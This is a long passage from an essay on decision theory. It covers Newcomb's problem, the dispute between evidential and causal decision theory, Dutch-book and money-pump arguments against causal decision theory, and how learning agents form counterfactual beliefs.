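The conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is R, EDT favours one box whenever 1,000,000R is greater than 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R), or when R is above 50.05%. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%, but Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one.

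Two-boxers often argue for their choice without calculating anything. The opaque box is either full or empty, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both. But Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, point out that arguments of this form can fail. An extortionist tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windscreen unless she pays him $10. Whether the windscreen ends up intact or broken, she is $10 better off not paying. Yet she should obviously pay, because paying influences whether it gets broken. The argument is safe only for facts that the act doesn't influence. So a two-boxer who uses it is already assuming that the opaque box's contents would have been the same whichever choice you made.

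Nozick supports this assumption with the case of a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards scholarship. The son would be somewhat happier as an academic than as a baseball player. It would be absurd for him to choose baseball to make it less likely that he has the gene. His choice changes his and our estimates of who his father is, but not the fact itself. Nozick asks one-boxers how their case differs. He also concedes that a clear case can't settle a difficult one by itself, since whatever makes the second case difficult might also change the answer.

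### What each party believes

The predictor knows what is in the opaque box but can't be certain what you will do. An onlooker who can't see into the box is unsure about both. Suppose this onlooker gives probability p to your taking only the opaque box. If they accept the predictor's record, their probability that the box is full has to be

P(full) = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.98p.

At p = 0.5, a ticket that pays $1 if the opaque box is full is worth 50 cents to the onlooker. It is worth 99 cents once they have seen you take only the opaque box, or one cent once they have seen you take both. Anyone could make a certain profit from an onlooker who accepted the predictor's record but quoted prices that didn't fit together this way.

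For the onlooker with p = 0.5, the four possibilities have these probabilities:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| You take both boxes | 0.5% | 49.5% |

You may have a different opinion about what you will do, and so a different p. But unless you know something special about yourself, you should agree with the onlooker about how likely the box is to be full given each act.

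The predictor's 99% accuracy has to hold separately for each act. Neal recounts that Stalnaker at first saw no mystery in a predictor who was right 90% of the time, because he supposed that nearly everyone would take both boxes and the predictor could forecast that every time. Such a predictor would have an excellent overall record but would be wrong about every one-boxer, who would always find the opaque box empty. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes.

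CDT and EDT can both accept the table of probabilities. To find where they part, we can use the averaging formula given earlier with the matching condition. The probability that the opaque box would be full if you took it alone is

P(one > full) = P(one) · P(full | one) + P(both) · P(one > full | both).

With p = 0.5, the matching condition fixes the first term at 0.5 · 0.99 = 0.495. A causal decision theorist thinks the contents would have been the same whatever you chose, so the last factor is the probability that the box is full given that you take both, or 0.01. The total is then 0.5, which equals P(full). The total would be 0.99, EDT's figure, only if the last factor were 0.99.

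The dispute is about what people who take both boxes would have found in the opaque box if they had taken it alone. In 99 cases out of 100, the causal decision theorist says "nothing". A one-boxer who uses counterfactuals has to say "a million dollars", though a one-boxer may instead say, like Oesterheld, that counterfactuals shouldn't guide decisions. The onlooker's bets can't settle the dispute, because each pays according to what the agent did and what was in the box, so the agent, the predictor and the onlooker can agree about everything they could bet on and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise.

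The amount a two-boxer can expect to get is the same under CDT and EDT. As you become certain that you will take both boxes, f falls to 0.01, and your choice is worth $11,000 under both theories. But the option you give up is worth $10,000 under CDT and $990,000 under EDT.

### What the agent is allowed to know

Neal, a statistician, argues in a paper of August 2026 that someone with plenty of money and few scruples could set up Newcomb's problem today, with a predictor who is only fairly good. Philosophers have often doubted that anyone could really face the problem. The paper lists thirteen conditions for a valid version, some of them practical. For example, the participant must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, care only about the money, and play only once.

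Two of the conditions connect the points of view. One is that an outside observer, going by past cases, finds the predictor equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. The other is that nothing the participant knows should change that figure for them, given the act they choose. The second doesn't follow from the first. Suppose all participants choose at random, half taking one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the two groups apart forecasts one box for everyone in the first group and two for everyone in the second. The observer correctly finds the predictor 80% accurate about each act. But a participant who has decided on a probability of 0.8 can work out that the box is full, so they know the forecast is right if they end up taking one box and wrong if they take both.

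A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger goes wrong in a similar way. A contestant on a game show says that the predictor asked her only one question, whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. She should then take both boxes according to either EDT or CDT, and Neal concludes that this is not a Newcomb problem.

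A predictor who sorts people into groups can still produce a genuine Newcomb problem. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a first group, in which 5% would take one box, and 20% are in a second group, in which 55% would. The predictor forecasts one box for everyone in the second group and for a random 13.9% of the first. These forecasts are right for 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take both. If the groups depend on something like a gene variant, participants may not know which group they are in. They should then believe the predictor has a 77% chance of being right about them, whichever act they choose. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $770,000 and taking both is worth $231,000.

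A participant can even know which group they belong to, provided they don't know how its members tend to choose. Their own choice is then evidence about the others in the group, and so about the forecast. With two groups of equal size and suitably even-handed prior beliefs, the accuracy the participant should expect still equals the predictor's overall accuracy. If the groups differ in size, the two figures can differ. When the overall accuracy is 70% and the groups contain 80% and 20% of the population, someone with uniform prior beliefs should expect an accuracy of about 72% in the larger group and 63% in the smaller.

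The predictor also has to be as accurate as participants believe it is, which is a case of calibration. The accuracy figure people hear may affect their choices, and therefore how accurately anyone can predict them. Neal's solution is to run fake trials in which people believe a stated figure, calculate the accuracy their choices would allow, and repeat with a lower figure if the first was too high.

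Shafir and Tversky ran something like a single fake trial in 1992. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choices from their earlier answers, and 65% took one box. There was no such program, and the stakes were around a dollar. Looking back, the experimenters found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices, but it would probably do worse on new participants because they chose it using the same 40 people.

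### Advice from a friend who can see inside

Suppose the participant in Neal's 77% example learns which group they are in. If they are in the second group, the box is certainly full, and EDT values taking one box at $1,000,000 and both at $1,001,000. If they are in the first, the box is full with probability 13.9% whatever they do, and EDT values taking one box at $139,000 and both at $140,000. So EDT recommends taking both boxes to a participant who knows their group, whichever it is, but one box to a participant who doesn't. This is because most one-boxers belong to the second group, so taking one box is evidence of being in that group, but only to someone who doesn't already know their group.

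George Schlesinger imagined a well-wisher who looks inside the opaque box and wants you to do as well as possible. Whether the box is full or empty, the well-wisher hopes you will take both boxes. In Gary Drescher's version, you start to ask a friend who can see inside which choice would leave you richer, then realise that you already know the answer. Nozick had used a similar idea against a physicist who suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until someone opened it. He asked what you would choose if the far side of the box were transparent and somebody had been staring into it for a week.

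The principle behind the argument, as Schwarz states it in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, is that if you would prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B now. Schwarz finds this persuasive, partly because anyone who violates it will have trouble carrying out their plans. Suppose you choose one box, then learn what is in it, and may switch to taking both boxes for a small fee. Whatever you learn, you will pay to switch, so you could never carry out a plan to take only one box.

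Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* gives a purer case. Two boxes each contain $100 if an infallible predictor forecast that you would take the left box, and $10 if it forecast that you would take the right. EDT values the left box at $100 and the right at $10, so if you followed it, you would pay up to $90 to take the left. A friend who could see inside would think you were wasting money, since the right box contains the same amount and is free. On the causalist diagnosis that Gallow sets out, you control what you should believe about the contents and mistake this for control over the contents, and imagining a better-informed onlooker corrects the mistake.

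Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies with a counterexample. You can spend your money on armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink. You care much more about surviving than about drinking, so you should buy the armour. But suppose a time-traveller could tell you whether you will survive. Given either answer, armour would seem a waste of money and you would prefer drink, yet apparently you should still buy the armour.

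Schwarz denies that you would prefer drink given either answer. If you learn that you will die and then decide against armour, you should think it quite likely that armour would have saved you, so you can't be content with your decision. Schwarz suspects that people's intuitions about this case divide as they do about Newcomb's problem. The case also resembles the moviegoer's, because whether you survive depends on whether you wear armour. A defender of the friend's advice can restrict the principle to questions whose answers your act doesn't influence. The principle then no longer applies to the armour case, but it still applies to the opaque box.

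But the restriction makes the principle less useful against a one-boxer. EDT agrees that a friend who looks inside and sees the money should, in your place, take both boxes, because your act is no longer evidence about the contents once you know what they are. So the one-boxer can accept that the friend is right about what an informed person should do and still ask why an uninformed person should do the same. Advice that you can foresee tells you nothing new about the box. The two-boxer answers that the friend wants what you want and knows everything you know and more. That is a good reason to defer to the friend about what is in the box, but the friend has no special knowledge of whether the evidence your act provides should count in favour of doing it.

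In some cases, an agent should reject foreseeable advice even by a two-boxer's standards. In an example from Spencer and Wells, you can take box A, box B or an envelope with $40 in it. The boxes contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate you has put it all in B if they predicted you would take A, all in A if they predicted B, and $50 in each if they predicted the envelope. You know that a friend who could see inside would tell you to take a box, because at least one has $50 or more, but you don't know which box the friend would name. According to CDT, you should also leave the envelope, because the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, so the higher is at least $50. But whichever box you take will probably be empty, and Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope.

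Spencer and Wells are still two-boxers. They argue that in Newcomb's problem you know which option has the greater "actual value", the value of the outcome that would result if you chose it, and that this knowledge can guide you. They assume that there is a fact about what would result from each option, including the one you don't take. This is a good argument for someone who already holds the objective view, but it will not persuade Ahmed, because he rejects the idea of an objectively right option.

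### "My action" and the action of the computer I run on

Two-boxers imagine the agent's act changing while yesterday's forecast stays the same. Jessica Taylor, who writes on the foundations of decision theory, argues that an agent may be wrong to suppose this about itself. Taylor's agent believes that it runs on a certain computer, C, meaning that its observations and actions always match C's. It could discover that this is false by checking C's records. The agent can then ask what follows if "I" take one box, or what would happen if something outside C changed what C does.

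These questions can have different answers. Suppose that a second computer, C′, has the same program as C, starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. The agent gets 10 points if C′ cooperates and one more point if C defects. Changing C's output from outside would not affect C′, so defecting always gains a point. CDT evaluates the choice this way and recommends defecting. But if the agent supposes "I cooperate", it can infer that C cooperates and that C′ does too, since the two machines are alike. It expects 10 points for cooperating and one for defecting, so it cooperates.

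Taylor calls this subjective implication decision theory. The agent works out what its own beliefs imply about each action and picks the action with the best implied result. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, it believes that the opaque box is full if and only if it takes that box alone. It infers that it will get $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one.

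This theory is subjective, but the agent can partly test it. The agent can check "if I take both boxes, I get $1,000" by taking both, much as the matching condition requires. In any one round it can check only the statement about the action it takes, so it still relies on an untested belief about the other action. Taylor later noted that the theory is open to the spurious counterfactuals of the five-and-ten problem, and that the agent could avoid them in the same way, by taking any action it has proved it won't take. Taylor also came to see the theory as very close to EDT. If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the strict "if and only if" no longer holds, and the natural replacement is a conditional probability.

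Taylor argues that whether an action is determined depends on the standpoint, so an agent that runs on a deterministic computer can still treat its action as open. The agent can't establish in advance that it will take a particular action, because it can refute any such claim by doing something else. Simulating C doesn't help, because the moment of choice will have passed by the time the agent's simulation reaches it. A much faster machine could run the simulation and report the result, but the report would then be one of C's inputs and might change what C does. The machine would have to know how C would respond to the report before deciding what to report. A predictor who keeps the forecast secret doesn't face this obstacle and can establish in advance what the agent will do.

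Taylor compares this to frames of reference in physics, where two observers can disagree about how fast something is moving without either being wrong. A critic objected that the third-person view overrides the first-person view, so someone who feels like a million dollars but doesn't have a million in the bank is not a millionaire. The critic added that relativity makes some quantities depend on the observer, but not the speed of light, and that determinism is supposed to be a property of the whole universe. Taylor replied that there is no view from nowhere, and that what people call the third-person view is the first-person view of somebody at another time and place.

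The critic seems right about determinism in the ordinary sense. If the laws and the past entail an action, they entail it for everybody, including those who don't know it. But Taylor's decision theory needs only the weaker claim that the agent can't know its action before it chooses. The predictor can then be nearly certain about the action while the agent leaves it open, and neither is mistaken.

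The two sets of beliefs are compatible only if the agent doesn't see the forecast. Suppose both boxes are transparent and an agent takes both if the second box is full and only the second if it is empty. No forecast about this agent can be right. Saying that the predictor is accurate is therefore partly a claim about what the agent observes, and anyone who describes the problem has to make sure that the predictor's accuracy is compatible with the agent's observations.

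### Causation as the objective side of evidence

Price proposes ending the dispute by changing how we think about causation, and he models the change on David Lewis's account of chance. Lewis held that people who know the chance of an event should normally have a credence equal to it, and that this link to credence was part of what made something a chance. He allowed an exception for people with direct evidence of how a chance event turns out. Someone who sees heads in a reliable crystal ball should be confident of heads even if they know the coin is fair.

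Ned Hall and others suggested removing the exception. In a world with reliable crystal balls, they would say that the chances are strange and already reflect the crystal balls' evidence, so credence still follows chance. Price makes the same move for causation. In Newcomb's problem, your act is a sort of crystal ball that shows what the predictor did yesterday. Lewis would let a real crystal ball guide your credences and actions, but would not let you choose an act because of what it indicates about the box. Price sees a tension here and attributes it to Lewis being more of a subjectivist about chance than about causation.

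Price thinks it is part of the nature of causation that causal beliefs constrain the conditional credences that EDT uses. EDT and CDT are then the subjective and objective sides of one practice, like credence and chance, and they can't conflict for long. On this view, causation is strange in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem, where nothing weakens the link between your choice and the boxes' contents, and you should take one box. In more realistic versions, Price sides with the two-boxers and argues that evidentialists should too.

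The proposal adds a consistency condition to the matching condition, requiring counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree. It doesn't need an independent fact to make the counterfactual true. Price expects critics to call this a verbal trick, because relabelling the dependence as causal doesn't put any money in the box. The case of the informed friend strengthens this complaint. The friend can see what is in the box, so for them your act is no evidence about its contents. It therefore seems that the friend should deny that you have any influence over the box while you affirm it, which is an odd disagreement to have about causation.

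Gallow takes from Roberts an example that is even harder for views of this kind. Santa has given you and your sister one present each, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them, and an oracle who sees the future tells you that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. Roberts argues that putting the sticker on your own present is a rational way to get the toy, and infers that doing so would cause Santa to have given it to you. Gallow assumes that the sticker has no such power. In Gallow's view, if you have the coal and were to put the sticker on your own present, it would still contain coal, and the oracle's announcement would have had to be different.

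Newcomb raised a puzzle for people who believe in backward causation. Suppose the predictor writes a whole number on a slip of paper and puts it in the opaque box, and you win the million only if the number is prime. Your choice can't make a number prime. Nozick answered that it wouldn't need to, because a believer in backward causation would say that your choice affects which number the predictor wrote.

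### What the forecast depends on

One-boxers often point out that they end up richer. Lewis called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked" and held that it proves nothing if the predictor richly rewards one-boxers before they choose. In a June 2026 paper, Sjölander replaces this exchange with an explicit test of which decision theory would make people richest on average if a policy-maker could bring everyone up to follow it.

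The model has a variable for the agent's decision theory, which may influence both the act and the forecast. The act itself has no effect on the forecast. Suppose that everyone's beliefs are correct, that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, and that the chance of each forecast depends only on which act a theory dictates. If everyone followed CDT, they would all take the extra $1,000. But the predictor might also leave more boxes empty. Write Δ for the increase in the probability of a two-box forecast when people follow CDT instead of EDT. The average gain from CDT is then

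1,000 − 1,000,000Δ,

so CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001 and EDT does better if it is above.

The predictor's accuracy doesn't determine Δ. In Neal's example with two groups, the predictor looks only at something like a gene variant. Teaching a participant a different decision theory wouldn't change their genes or, therefore, the forecast. So Δ is zero and following CDT earns $1,000 more, even though an onlooker would rightly give 77% odds on the forecast. If the predictor instead measures brain activity that reflects how a person makes decisions, Δ could be close to 1.

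Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require the predictor to simulate participants' thoughts. If anything with the right functional organisation is conscious, as functionalists hold, the simulated person would have the same experiences as the real one, and you would not know which you were. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose you give this a probability of one half and want the real participant to be rich. Taking one box then gains half a million dollars in expectation and costs at most $1,000, so CDT recommends it. Neal therefore thinks that CDT gives the right answer in every version, which is to take both boxes if the predictor sorts people into groups and one box if the predictor simulates you. In Sjölander's model, the act never affects the forecast, so CDT agents always take both boxes and do badly when Δ is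 large.

Δ can be estimated by experiment, unlike the counterfactual about what a particular two-boxer would have found. Researchers could teach one decision theory to a random half of the participants before the predictor examines them, teach another to the rest, and compare the forecasts. The result would help someone decide how to train others, or themselves, before the examination. A causal decision theorist can accept any result, and agree that it would have been worth becoming a one-boxer last week, while still taking both boxes today.

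## A bookmaker who trades on the agent's own action

A subjectivist who requires only the matching condition must let one-boxers and two-boxers keep their opposing counterfactuals, but Demski thinks coherence requires more. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectation of an action differs from its conditional expectation, a bookmaker can guarantee that the agent loses money, so the two should be equal. If that is right, a consistency condition alone favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, without any fact about what two-boxers would have found.

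### What a Dutch book is meant to prove

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one, but that together lose them money whatever happens. In an example from *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014), Alan has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. He should therefore be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if the first claim is true, and 50p for one that pays £1 if the second is. Exactly one ticket will pay, so he spends £1.10 to get £1.

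Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in the 1920s. Later writers proved that anyone whose betting odds violate the axioms of probability is open to a Dutch book, and that, with some restrictions on the bets, anyone whose odds obey them is not. What this proves about belief is less clear. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, Alan can refuse to bet, and if a bookmaker took the other side of both bets, Alan would be certain to gain 10p. So the fault can't be that he will lose money. On a reading that goes back to Ramsey, the loss is only a symptom of inconsistency, because Alan prices the two tickets at £1.10 when together they are certain to pay £1. Even this reading assumes that he values a pair of tickets at the sum of their separate values.

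### Two prices for one ticket

Suppose you are about to choose between actions a and b, and you think you are equally likely to take either. Your conditional expectation for a is $10, but your counterfactual expectation is only $5. This is compatible with the matching condition. By the averaging formula given earlier, with x for what you think a would have brought in the cases where you don't take it,

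5 = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · x,

so x = 0. You expect a to bring $10 if you take it, and you think it would have brought nothing if you don't.

Before you choose, a bookmaker offers you a ticket. If you take a, she will pay you whatever a brings, minus $5. (If a brings less than $5, you pay her the difference.) If you take b, the ticket is void. You value it as you would any other bet on a future event:

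0.5 · (10 − 5) = $2.50.

She asks for $1, and you buy it.

As you make your choice, she offers to buy the ticket back for 50 cents. You now have four options, since you can take either action and either keep or sell the ticket. CDT evaluates them by counterfactual expectations. If you took a, you would expect a to bring $5, so the ticket would be worth 5 − 5 = $0. If you took b, the ticket would be void. Selling therefore looks 50 cents better than keeping, whichever action you prefer.

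| | You take a | You take b |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the ticket | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Sale of the ticket | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Net result of the trades | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |

The bookmaker needs only your two expectations and your probability for a, all of which you also know. She doesn't need to know what you will do. If the counterfactual expectation is higher, she reverses the ticket, so that it pays that expectation minus whatever a brings. If the two expectations are equal, the ticket is worth nothing at either time, so she has no difference in value to trade on.

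This is Demski's revised argument. An earlier version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, reverses the order of the trades. In its example, Death has predicted whether you will stay in Damascus or run, and will be waiting wherever you go. While you are choosing, CDT gives you an even chance of escape, so you pay 1 unit for a side bet that pays 3 if you survive. Once you have acted, you are sure you will die, and you sell the bet for half a unit.

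A critic replied that the trick fails in other cases, such as the robot that goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged it. To exploit the robot's low expectations of going right, a bookmaker must first offer it a bet that makes going right attractive. But a robot with a good reason to go right no longer has to treat going right as a sign of damage, so the gap between its expectations closes. Demski answered that the bookmaker could sell the ticket before the choice and make the stakes tiny. The ticket then looks worthless when the agent chooses, so it doesn't tempt the agent towards either action.

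### A seller who fills the boxes you won't buy

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a simpler way for a causal decision theorist to lose money. A seller offers you two boxes for $1 each. You may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. Whichever box you buy, it contains money with probability 0.25, so you should expect to lose

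1 − 0.25 · 3 = $0.25.

EDT recommends buying nothing. For CDT, let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be your probabilities that she predicted you would buy neither box, the first box or the second. The first box has money in it with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. The corresponding box seems worth at least

0.5 · 3 − 1 = $0.50,

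and CDT tells you to buy a box.

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can complain that the predictor gave one-boxers better options. That complaint has less force here, because you could have refused to bet and kept your money.

The loss so far is only an expected one, and the two theories disagree about expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer you the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she says she will cancel the offer if you pay her 20 cents. You know you will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday, you treat that purchase like any other future event, and you expect to lose 25 cents on it. So you pay the 20 cents, although you could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An evidential decision theorist who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too.

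The seller doesn't need to predict very accurately. If she is right 55% of the time about which box you will buy, she can put $2.10 in the other one. Under CDT, at least one box is still worth 5 cents or more above its price to you, while she pays out on average only 0.45 · 2.10, or about 95 cents, for each dollar she receives. Many people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. The seller also doesn't need to know more than you do, since somebody else could make the prediction and give her the boxes already sealed.

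### Can the agent get away?

Demski's bookmaker can take no more than your initial value for the ticket, which is the probability of the action times the gap between the two expectations. In the earlier Newcomb problem, with probability p of taking one box, this comes to

p(1 − p) · $980,000.

That is $245,000 at p = 0.5, $9,702 at p = 0.01, and nothing at p = 0. Demski suggests that agents with limited reasoning, who can't avoid every small loss, may therefore keep larger gaps for less likely actions.

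The bookmaker can't exploit a two-boxer who is certain of taking both boxes. EDT and CDT agree about the value of two-boxing, and no ticket on one-boxing has a positive price. If someone supplies a conditional expectation for one-boxing despite its zero probability, the bookmaker can pay the agent to accept an unfavourable ticket on it, but she profits only if the agent then does what it was certain it wouldn't do. Demski replies that real agents seldom know exactly what they will do, and that a decision theory should also give good advice to agents who are unsure. Both points seem right, but the argument still doesn't cover acts of probability zero.

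The source of the uncertainty also matters. Suppose you are sure you will choose b, but your hand might slip and take a. You choose "b and sell". If your hand slips, you may still be holding a ticket worth $5 in expectation, so your loss isn't certain. Demski accepts that such an agent escapes, but objects that CDT still recommends the losing trades. Or suppose you are unsure only because you expect news before you choose. The news might raise your counterfactual expectation for a to $9. The ticket would then be worth $4 if you took a, and you wouldn't sell it for 50 cents. So the book works only against an agent who is still unsure which action it will choose when the second offer arrives, and whose expectations haven't changed in the meantime.

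You could refuse to bet on your own actions, or even deny that you should have probabilities for them while you deliberate. Some philosophers hold that a deliberating agent should treat its act as independent of the past, in which case even EDT recommends taking both boxes. Schwarz defends CDT but, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, agrees with Ahmed that this requirement is unmotivated. Refusing individual bets protects your money but, as with Alan, doesn't change the two valuations.

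Foresight looks more promising. If you know that you will sell the $1 ticket for 50 cents, you can simply decline to buy it. But the bookmaker can stop this by making her second offer to everybody, as *Dutch-Booking CDT* does. As you choose, she gives you 50 cents if you agree to pay her whatever a brings, minus $5, should you take a. CDT tells you to accept whether or not you own a ticket. You can foresee this too. Without a ticket, your expected result from the trades is

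0.50 − 0.5 · (10 − 5) = −$2.00,

while with a ticket the two obligations cancel and you lose only 50 cents. So a foresighted agent buys the ticket as insurance against its own later trade, for much the same reason that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer pays 20 cents on Monday.

### Changing one's mind before the sale

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the boxes by the beliefs you have before deliberating. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option has to look best at the time you choose it. The more inclined you are to buy one box, the more confident you become that the money is in the other, so you can't settle on either. You can't settle on buying nothing either, because both boxes would then probably be full. So you should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how your indecision will end, you can expect a profit,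 and you have no reason to pay on Monday.

The same reply works against Demski's bookmaker. In the example, your counterfactual expectation for a is 10p dollars, where p is your probability of taking it. As you settle on a, p approaches 1 and the expectation approaches $10. The ticket is then worth nearly $5 to you, so you keep it. You sell only if you settle on b. Demski is right that an agent still considering an action doesn't yet know that it will take it, but on Schwarz's version the agent can't finish choosing until its beliefs about what it will do match its inclination.

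This defence is weaker if other people can also predict the indecision. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program can predict exactly what it will do. They also let her empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Schwarz accepts that the problem then has no stable solution. He suggests either that buying nothing is still better than buying a box, or that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. In the second case, paying 20 cents makes sense for someone who expects that they would otherwise foolishly buy a box.

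A case of Gallow's, which Schwarz also discusses, is harder to answer. You take one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box you will end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the third. Suppose you hold A. If you are inclined to keep it, B contains $100, so swapping would gain $40. If you are inclined to swap, B is empty and A contains the debt, so swapping costs $60 and keeping A would cost $100. CDT recommends swapping in both cases, and if the predictor is right you lose $60. A follower of EDT keeps the first box and breaks even. Schwarz admits this is odd but compares it to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts the debt in a causal decision theorist's first box only after foreseeing the swap.

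### Is it irrational to be exploitable?

Even people who accept ordinary Dutch book arguments often doubt those that need trades at different times. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from David Christensen, someone has swallowed a drug that will convince him in an hour that he can fly. A bookmaker can profit by trading with him before and after the drug takes effect, but it would still be absurd for him to start believing now that he will be able to fly.

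In that example, the drug explains why the two valuations differ. Oesterheld and Conitzer find similar explanations for some inconsistencies in both decision theories. A causal decision theorist would pay to commit to one box before being examined by the predictor, but takes both boxes afterwards, because a commitment can no longer affect the contents. An evidential decision theorist would likewise commit to one box before looking into two transparent boxes, but take both after seeing the contents. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday in the seller's game, or between the sale of Demski's ticket and its repurchase.

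A causal decision theorist can answer that the question has changed. Before the choice, you ask what the ticket will pay, and during the choice you ask what each action would bring about, which CDT has always treated as a different question. This is a fair description of CDT, but it makes the sale look worse. If you take action a and sell, you get 50 cents for a ticket that you valued at $2.50 a moment ago and would value at $5 as soon as you had taken a.

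Other defenders deny that losing money shows a decision theory is wrong. Schwarz describes a game in which a causal decision theorist paired with a clone always loses $5, and holds that CDT still chooses correctly. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, constructs a case with several choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and argues that such cases exist for almost any pair of theories. This argument is a good reply to someone who merely compares winnings, but it doesn't answer the charge that an agent has given the same ticket two prices without learning anything new.

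The charge applies to agents who are still unsure when they evaluate their options, but not to the confident two-boxer's belief about taking one box.

### What experience can't correct

Experience might change this belief even if the bookmaker can't. Demski tests this with what *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls Permissive CDT. Its counterfactuals obey the matching condition and perhaps further axioms weak enough to allow two-boxing. The agent always takes the action that looks counterfactually best. It isn't forced to explore, so it experiments only if it expects to learn something useful for later rounds.

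Suppose this agent plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a perfect predictor, with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one. It takes only the large box with probability p. It assigns most of its credence to the ordinary causal hypothesis, under which taking only the large box would bring 10p dollars on average and taking both would bring 1 + 10p. Under a rival hypothesis, taking only the large box would bring $10 and taking both would bring $1.

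In a round where everyone can predict the choice, the hypotheses agree about the action taken and there is little to learn. If p is near zero, for example, both give about $1 for taking two boxes. A more informative round would be one in which the value of experimenting makes the two actions look about equally good overall, so that p = 0.5. The agent's beliefs about that round's payoffs then change as follows:

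| | Before the choice | After taking one box and getting $10 | After taking two boxes and getting $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box would bring | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| Two boxes would bring | $6 | $11 | $1 |

After taking one box, the agent must accept, by the matching condition, that one box brings $10. But it also concludes that two boxes would have brought $11, since the large box had $10 in it. No observation can refute this, because the agent didn't take two boxes in that round. If it takes both in a later round and gets $1, it concludes that the large box was empty that time. It can get $10 for one box and $1 for two over many rounds without ever doubting the causal hypothesis.

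Demski describes the agent's beliefs as prices in a logical inductor, the betting market from the five-and-ten problem. A trader who believes the rival hypothesis buys a claim on the one-box payoff for $5 and sells a claim on the two-box payoff for $6. If the agent takes one box, the claims rise to $10 and $11, so the trader gains $5 on the first, loses $5 on the second, and breaks even. If the agent takes two boxes, both prices fall by $5 and the trader again breaks even. Demski suspects that no strategy for this trader makes a profit, but leaves the question open.

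The agent's belief may even be reasonable. Sam Eisenstat, who favoured the permissive theory until persuaded otherwise by Demski's Dutch book argument, once suggested that the agent might think the predictor rewards experiments. The agent would then expect $10 for taking one box as an experiment, but nothing for taking one box for its own sake. Since it never takes one box for its own sake, it can't find out whether doing so would pay. Demski accepts that learning is impossible if the predictor really works like this, but doesn't think this justifies a rule that lets the causal hypothesis win forever. An agent ought to be able to learn the value of a ten-dollar bill by taking one, and such a permissive rule could prevent that.

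### Bets that come back

The outcome is different if the market refunds every bet on an action that the agent doesn't take. Suppose the rival trader makes the same two trades. If the agent takes one box, the trader gains $5 on the first trade and gets a refund on the second. If the agent takes two boxes, the trader gets a refund on the first and gains $5 on the second, having sold for $6 a claim that pays $1. The trader grows richer in both cases, so the prices move towards $10 and $1, and one box soon looks better.

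Bettors can build a refundable bet from ordinary ones. Suppose you want to bet on heads, on condition that somebody tosses a fair coin. You buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is tossed and lands heads, and another that pays 50 cents if nobody tosses it. With t for the probability of a toss, the two tickets cost

0.5t + 0.5(1 − t) = 50 cents.

If nobody tosses the coin, the second ticket gives you your 50 cents back. The fair price of the whole bet is the probability of heads given a toss. Likewise, the fair price of a refundable bet on an action's payoff is the expected payoff given that action, so an agent that chooses by these prices follows EDT.

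The refunds take the two-boxer's belief about the $11 out of the market without showing that it was wrong, so a causal decision theorist can fairly object that the new prices measure something else. But a subjectivist can reply that no observation was relevant to what the old prices measured. If counterfactuals are part of a model that is supposed to guide action, it is reasonable to prefer those that experience can correct.

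Demski therefore wants a more restrictive theory, in which an agent's counterfactual expectations approach its conditional expectations as it learns, at least when it gets good feedback. Demski doesn't want the agent simply to compute counterfactual expectations from conditional ones, because a proof about its own action can distort a conditional expectation. Ordinary refundable bets are therefore not a complete solution, and Demski leaves open how to construct refundable bets that such proofs don't affect.

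## The Troll Bridge: when a proof about one's own action misleads

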